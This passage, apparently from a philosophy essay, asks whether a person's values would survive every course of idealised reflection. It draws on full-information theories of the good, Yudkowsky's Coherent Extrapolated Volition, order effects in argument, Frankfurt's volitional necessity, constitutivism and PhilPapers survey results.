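| Value | Now | After reading | After travelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concern for wild animals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loyalty to her country | Yes | Yes | No |

Only honesty is in her core. Her attitude to wild animals changes and then settles in the same place on both courses. That definite answer would be useful to someone who wanted to extrapolate her values, but it doesn't support claim 3, because she acquired the value through reflection. Her loyalty to her country is oblique in Taylor's sense, since what happens to it depends on which course she takes.

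Other people may end up with different values. Ruth's brother might finish every course loyal to his country and indifferent to honesty. He and Ruth would then each have a core, but the two cores would have nothing in common. This would not refute claim 3, which is about individuals, but it would count against the hope that reflection will lead everyone to the same values.

The core depends on which courses of reflection are acceptable. Accepting more courses can never enlarge it. Brain surgery could presumably remove any value, so if it counts as reflection, the core is empty. Honesty could also easily be kept in the core by rejecting every course on which Ruth gives it up. A fair test therefore has to define the acceptable courses without considering which values they lead to.

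### Theories that define value by an end point

Many philosophers have defined what is good for a person in terms of what that person would want after full information and reflection, although few of them were looking for values that never change. Loeb (1995) describes the usual motivation in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*. A thirsty man stops wanting a drink when he learns that it is poison. He stops wanting to see a certain man hanged when he learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. More information seems to have improved his desires, so it is natural to think that full information would improve them as much as possible.

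In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that the person undergoing it repeatedly and vividly pictures every fact that would affect a particular desire. The facts come from the science of the day and publicly available evidence, and the reflection is supposed to be free of value judgements. Suppose a man wants a prestigious job only because, as a boy, he thought his parents loved him for his good marks. After picturing this often enough, he may stop wanting the job. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive the procedure.

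Brandt's limit on the facts makes it easier to imagine carrying out the procedure, but it makes a person's good depend on when they live, which Loeb objects is implausible. A smoker in 1900 could have completed the procedure and still wanted to smoke, and few people would conclude that smoking was good for him.

Michael Smith, who also defended the Humean theory of motivation, sets a higher standard in *The Moral Problem* (1994). His fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has made her desires as coherent and unified as she can. Smith holds that a person has reason to do whatever her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual situation. Watson's squash player shows why the actual situation matters. A fully rational player would walk over and shake his opponent's hand, but the actual player is so angry that he might hit his opponent if he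 got that close. So his rational self would want him to leave the court.

Smith thinks that when we talk about reasons, we presuppose that all fully rational people would end up wanting the same things done in the same circumstances. He accepts that if they would not, nobody has reasons in his sense. David Sobel disputed that rational people would agree in a 1999 paper. Smith's best evidence is that moral arguments sometimes persuade people, but we would also expect this if most people in a discussion start with similar values.

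In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) develops the idea as a way to choose a goal for an extremely powerful AI. He proposes that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew this, he would ask for box B. Only his belief about how to get the diamond would change, so the example is consistent with a clean separation of values from beliefs.

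In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's extrapolated wishes because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it. The procedure lets Fred's desire to outgrow his hatred, which he stands by, remove his desire to kill. That is reasonable if we are looking for his values and not just his urges.

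Yudkowsky also describes how extrapolation can fail to give a clear answer. A person's extrapolated wishes have "spread" when they are unpredictable and "muddle" when they conflict, as with someone who would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. A value in Ruth's core would have no spread, because every course would lead to it, and little distance, because she already holds it.

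### Nobody can live every life

To choose between two lives, it seems helpful to know what each would be like from the inside. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a bird's-eye view that takes in all the points of view a person would have in her different possible lives. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this ideal is unworkable. His main argument goes roughly as follows:

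1. A person can properly evaluate some lives only if she knows what it is like to live them.
2. Living one life can make her unable to experience another as someone who had lived only that life would.
3. To rank all her possible lives, she must know what each of them is like and compare them from a single point of view.
4. So nobody can properly rank all her possible lives.

Suppose a woman could become either a nun in an enclosed convent or a jazz trumpeter. If she spends forty years as a trumpeter and then enters the convent, she will know what she is missing. A nun who had entered at eighteen would not, and not knowing may be a large part of what her life is like. If the woman lives the two lives in the opposite order, her years in the convent will similarly change her experience of jazz clubs.

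Sobel considers giving her amnesia between the lives and restoring all her memories at the end. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* sets out his two objections. Suddenly remembering forty years in a convent is very different from living them, so she may misjudge them from her new point of view. She might also go mad, especially if she had to remember thousands of lives instead of two.

Premise 1 is the weakest. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky observes that if he became a heroin addict, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want anyone to count this as a reason to give him heroin. He can know that addicts feel this way without sharing the feeling. *Against utilitarianism* summarises a similar reply by the philosopher Anton Tupa, who doubts that knowing what something is like adds anything important to an evaluation. He thinks a well-informed judge could assess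 a life without adopting the point of view of the person living it. This seems right for heroin but less so for the convent, since someone who has never prayed could know every fact about a nun's day and still have little idea of what she gets from it.

One could also ask for less precision. Stephen Campbell, another philosopher the same essay summarises, points out that people compare flavours of ice cream well enough without a perfect method. We can be confident that a day with a good book is better than a day of being beaten, even if nobody could rank the convent against the jazz clubs.

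Sobel's argument matters less for claim 3 than for a definition of well-being, because we can find a value that the nun and the trumpeter share without judging whose life is better. If the nun, the trumpeter and every other version of the woman would refuse to betray a friend for money, loyalty to friends could be in her core even though none of them could rank all their lives.

Another of Sobel's objections does bear on the core. According to Murphy (1999), he argues that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Ruth has perhaps thirty years left, which affects how much she cares about finishing a book or making up with her brother. A version of her who could think for ten thousand years might find such things trivial. Sobel also suggests that an ideal version of a person could see her actual life the way we might see our own after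 severe brain damage, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead.

Yudkowsky suspects that this conclusion comes from a known inconsistency in people, who feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. The ideal adviser would see Ruth's life as a terrible loss compared with its own, while Ruth would see small improvements to her life as gains. If the adviser judged outcomes directly instead of as gains or losses, the worry about death might disappear, but the adviser might still be wrong about how much finishing the book matters to someone with thirty years to live.

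Rosati also asks why a fully informed self should have any authority over the actual person. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper, she thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. A woman's ideals about what kind of person to be might conflict with her present motives, and Rosati argues that adding information to those motives cannot properly settle what kind of person she should be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that the woman's ideals are among her motives, so a better-informed version of her would take them into account. This reply works if her ideals are definite enough, but someone still unsure what kind of person to be would have to form a value before information could bear on it.

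### Two orders, two end points

Full information might not settle what a person values if the order in which she meets facts and arguments matters. Suppose the student who gave up meat is deciding how much weight to give an animal's pain compared with an equally intense human pain. She starts at 0.5, counting the animal's pain half as much, and hears two arguments.

The infant argument is that a newborn can't reason or speak, yet nobody counts its pain for less. If the student already gives animals a weight of at least 0.4, she is sympathetic enough to be persuaded and raises the weight to 0.9. Otherwise she decides that babies are different because they are human, and leaves the weight unchanged.

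The mouse argument is that harvesting wheat injures many mice, so if their pain counted nearly as much as ours, making bread would be seriously wrong. If she already gives mouse pain a weight above 0.8, she accepts this conclusion. Otherwise she finds it absurd and changes the weight to 0.2.

| Order | Start | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants, then mice | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
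| Mice, then infants | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

She has heard the same arguments in both cases, and going over them again would change nothing. At 0.9, the infant argument keeps her there and the mouse argument no longer persuades her. At 0.2, the two arguments swap roles. Both positions are stable, and at either one she would think the other version of her had made a mistake.

It isn't enough to object that a rational person would consider both arguments together, because the student would still have to decide whether the absurdity about bread counts against the view about babies or the other way round, and neither argument settles that. A better objection is that full information would include the fact that the order mattered. On learning this, the versions at 0.9 and 0.2 might both become less sure of their views. They could then settle on a number in between, but each could also conclude that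 it had been lucky in the order it heard the arguments.

The numbers are invented, but order does affect even people whose job is to reflect. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which philosophers read dilemmas like the footbridge case affected their judgements, and even which general principles they later endorsed.

Velleman raises a similar problem about presentation. Brandt wants people to picture the facts vividly, but the same facts may have different effects on what a person wants when presented in a table, a photograph or a poem. A statistic about farm injuries and a film of one injured pig could affect the student to different degrees. Brandt would need a neutral way to choose the best presentation, and it is hard to see what that would be. Showing her all of them would raise the problem of order again.

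None of this proves that the core is empty. In the example, both versions of the student give animals a weight of at least 0.2, as she did at the start. If these were the only acceptable courses of reflection, her core would include the view that an animal's pain counts for something, but not an exact weight.

### Choosing the procedure

If different procedures lead to different values, someone has to choose between them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but turns its readers from altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether an ideal version of herself would read it. She might regard the book as brainwashing, but if she read it she would think that it had opened her eyes. The argument that her values can't settle this neutrally has four premises:

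1. Different procedures would leave her with different values.
2. No fact that is independent of her values makes one procedure the correct one.
3. If her present values choose the procedure, they may conflict or be mistaken, which is why she wanted to idealise them in the first place.
4. If her idealised values choose the procedure, she needs a procedure to find out what those are.

Her idealised values therefore depend either on present values that nobody has checked or on circular reasoning. The circular reasoning is uninformative because she would approve of most procedures after following them. For example, she will be glad of her choice whether she read the novel and became an egoist or refused to open it.

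The philosopher David Enoch doubts that these theories can explain why anyone should idealise. *Against utilitarianism* quotes his comparison with a watch. We check a watch's battery because we want the watch to show the real time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would not matter. Similarly, if a person's attitudes make things valuable for her, it is unclear why she should correct them first.

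Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives cases in which people do seem to need correction. A woman wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. The natural explanation is that she wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would get. Information makes her attitude apply to the real marriage, which is a reason to give it to her even if there are no independent facts about value. This answers Enoch in cases where someone lacks simple information. It doesn't help to choose between reading and not reading the novel, because the altruist already knows exactly what reading it would do to her.

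Premise 2 is the most controversial. Someone who believes in objective moral facts can say that the right procedure is the one most likely to discover them. But then the facts make something valuable, and the procedure's end point is only evidence about them. Someone who denies that values can be cleanly separated from beliefs could readily accept this, since discovering such a fact might change a person's basic values.

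### Settling for partial agreement

Defenders of these theories can accept that reflection has no single end point and look for what the possible end points share. Lewis (1989) holds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, including a full imaginative acquaintance with it. He admits that nothing may perfectly fit the ordinary idea of value, but thinks we can still use the word for whatever fits well enough. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests that a theory of a person's good should probably leave some cases open, just as a theory that specified exactly how many grains of sand make a heap would be suspicious.

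Yudkowsky's proposal allows for partial agreement. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would act only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes agreed. For instance, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The strength of preferences would also count, so a strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled preference of 60%.

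Yudkowsky also sets a lower standard for warnings than for instructions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The same pattern would appear in a core, because it is easier to believe that every version of Ruth would reject a world of paperclips than that they would all choose the same world.

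Partial agreement can therefore make claim 3 true while giving little guidance on how to live. The agreement also depends on the starting procedure. Yudkowsky says that different satisfactory starting definitions may lead to different stable end points, and he is willing to accept any of them if the result is a good place to live. That is sensible for someone designing a system, but deciding what counts as a good place to live is also a value judgement.

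*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests that many extrapolated versions of a person could form a parliament, voting on choices and trading with one another, so that no single adviser has to live every life. The parliament would always reach an answer, but it may be a compromise that none of the versions wanted. If half the versions of the student gave animals a weight of 0.9 and half gave them 0.2, they might settle on 0.55. Since no course of reflection ends at 0.55, the vote would have created that value.

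Another suggestion is to let the actual person choose which ideal self to listen to, or to have her change in small steps, with each version of her approving the next. Taylor gave Wei Dai a similar answer. This respects what the person cares about now and avoids sudden leaps to a version of her that she couldn't understand. But two sequences of small, approved steps can still end far apart if their first few steps differ.

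Aversion to one's own pain is probably the specific value most likely to survive. An ascetic may welcome pain, but usually as a discipline or a sacrifice, which he values for what it brings about or expresses. The aversion would fail to survive if some course of reflection left a person not minding agony that did no good to anyone. Some experienced meditators report that pain hardly troubles them. They may have lost the aversion, or they may no longer feel what they were averse to. In the second case, the aversion could survive even very unusual courses of reflection.

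### What people cannot help caring about

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a kind of caring that people can't give up at will and don't want to. In one of his examples, a mother decides it would be best to give up her child for adoption, but when the time comes, she finds she can't go through with it. Unlike an addict who wishes he could stop, she doesn't wish to be any different, because what stops her is her own love for the child.

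Frankfurt called this volitional necessity. He also argued, in *The Reasons of Love* (2004), that such love doesn't rest on a belief that the child is especially valuable. The child matters to her because she loves it. If that is right, learning that other children are cleverer or kinder gives her no reason to love hers less, so her love fits claim 2 well. It also counts as a value, because she stands by it.

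But being unable to stop caring about something today is different from keeping a value after any amount of reflection. Frankfurt's best-known example, Martin Luther's declaration that he could do no other than defy the Church, shows the difference. Luther wrote in 1545 that, as a young monk, he had been so devoted to the pope that he would have been ready to kill people who refused to obey the pope. Years of study came between the two attitudes, so the commitment Luther could not give up was itself a product of reflection.

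Volitional necessity might still protect a value indirectly, by affecting how a person reflects. The mother may refuse to dwell on how much freer she would be without the child. If a course of reflection is acceptable only when she is willing to take each step, then her own choices along the way, rather than a rule about results, exclude many of the courses that would weaken her love. But she cannot always tell where a line of thought will lead. She may begin by wondering whether she is too strict with the child and, years later, be unsure whether she loves the child or only the idea of being a mother.

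Frankfurt thought that some things matter to almost everyone in this way, such as staying alive, being in touch with other people and avoiding endless boredom. These are better candidates for a shared core than loyalty to one person. Even so, some hermits and some people who choose to die seem to have given up such concerns after long thought. Calling them ill or mistaken without independent evidence would again be judging the course of reflection by its result.

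### What agents cannot help wanting

Some philosophers look for values that anyone who acts must have. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, uses the name constitutivism for attempts to ground what people ought to do in aims or standards that are part of being an agent. He names Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman as its most influential recent defenders. If they are right, reflection could not remove these aims from anyone who remained an agent.

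Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) runs roughly like this:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
2. They answer by appeal to some idea of who they are, such as a parent, a teacher or a citizen.
3. They could give up any one of these identities, but they need to have some identity in order to act for reasons at all.
4. They need one because they are human, meaning creatures that reflect on what to do. So whoever treats an identity as a source of reasons must also value her own humanity.
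5. Reasons are public and not private to each person, so she must value other people's humanity too.

If the argument works, concern for others is part of everyone's core. The argument depends most on its last step, which is also the hardest to accept. A ruthless businessman can agree that his rivals' freedom gives them reasons, just as his own does for him, and still not see why their reasons should count for him. Korsgaard thinks he can't separate their reasons from his in this way, but many philosophers who have followed her argument carefully remain unconvinced.

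Velleman, who also criticised Brandt, claims less. On his view, every agent wants to understand what she is doing. He imagines someone walking up Fifth Avenue who realises that he has no idea why, and stops until he can remember. Every version of Ruth would plausibly keep this aim, but it would do little to guide her, because a cruel person can fully understand his own cruelty.

Enoch's objection to both is that a person could ask why she should care about being an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the aim that the theory says all agents have. If someone tells her that she isn't acting unless she tries to understand herself, she can answer that she is happy to do something almost the same instead. To persuade her, we would need to give her a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, but the theory was supposed to explain where reasons come from.

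The most common reply is that she has no real choice about being an agent, because asking whether to be one already involves weighing reasons, which is what agents do. But being unable to leave a practice doesn't obviously give someone a reason to care about it. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess all day may have no reason to want checkmate.

Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that defenders of constitutivism needn't find a reason to be an agent. The nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nothing required them to be agents, just as someone can have duties as a parent without ever having had a duty to become one. That seems a good answer to the demand for a further reason. But we already believe that parents have duties, whereas Korsgaard and Velleman still have to show that agency has the consequences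 they describe.

This debate is about whether agents ought to care, while claim 3 is about whether they would go on caring. If every acceptable course left Ruth an agent, and every agent wants to understand herself, Ruth would still have that wish at the end, even if Enoch is right that it has no special authority. But it might not be one of her values, because she could come to see her constant need to explain herself as a burden, as some people do when they take up meditation, and stop standing by it. And if some course led her to give up being an agent, perhaps by choosing a dreamless sleep, the wish would not survive even as a drive.

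### Whether long reflection brings philosophers together

Professional philosophers have thought about values for longer than most people and have access to much the same arguments, so their opinions are some evidence of whether reflection leads to agreement. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, surveyed 3,226 people in 2009, of whom 1,803 were philosophy faculty or had a PhD. A second survey in 2020 had 1,785 respondents. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives these rounded figures for 2020. Respondents could choose more than one answer or none, so the figures may not add up to 100.

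| Question | Share who accepted or leaned towards each answer |
|---|---|
| Which general theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Is it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances? | Yes 48%, no 44% |
| Would you enter a machine that gave you a lifetime of pleasant illusions? | No 77%, yes 13% |
| Should one push the man off the footbridge to save five? | No 56%, yes 22% |

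Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. Consequentialists deny this, and virtue ethicists start from the character of a good person. They disagree about the most basic questions in ethics, and decades of reflection have not ended the disagreement. Philosophers are also almost evenly divided on the student's question about meat, although most of them have probably heard the argument that persuaded her.

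Philosophers agree more about the experience machine. They tend to say they would stay out of it, which counts against the idea that everyone who thinks hard enough will end up valuing only pleasure. But the agreement may have nothing to do with reflection, because most people outside philosophy also say they would stay out. To find out what reflection adds, we would need to know what the same philosophers thought before they studied philosophy.

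Disagreement about theories can also make people's values seem further apart than they are. A deontologist and a consequentialist may both hate cruelty and keep their promises, and differ mainly in how they explain why. Philosophers are also unusual in having chosen a subject that rewards finding objections to each other's views, and forty years of part-time thought is very little compared with the reflection Yudkowsky has in mind. So their disagreement is better evidence that ordinary reflection doesn't produce agreement than that no reflection could.

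Comparing the results of the two surveys does not show whether individual philosophers' values changed. The organizers warn against comparing the main results directly, because the 2020 survey covered a different population. PhilPeople therefore offers separate comparisons, including one limited to people whom the first survey had also targeted, which comes closest to following the same people over time. But it reports the share of people who hold each view, so if ten philosophers became consequentialists while ten consequentialists changed their minds, the totals would stay the same. To learn whether eleven more years of thought had changed anyone's values, researchers would have to match each person's two sets of answers, then ask those who had switched whether they now wanted anything different.
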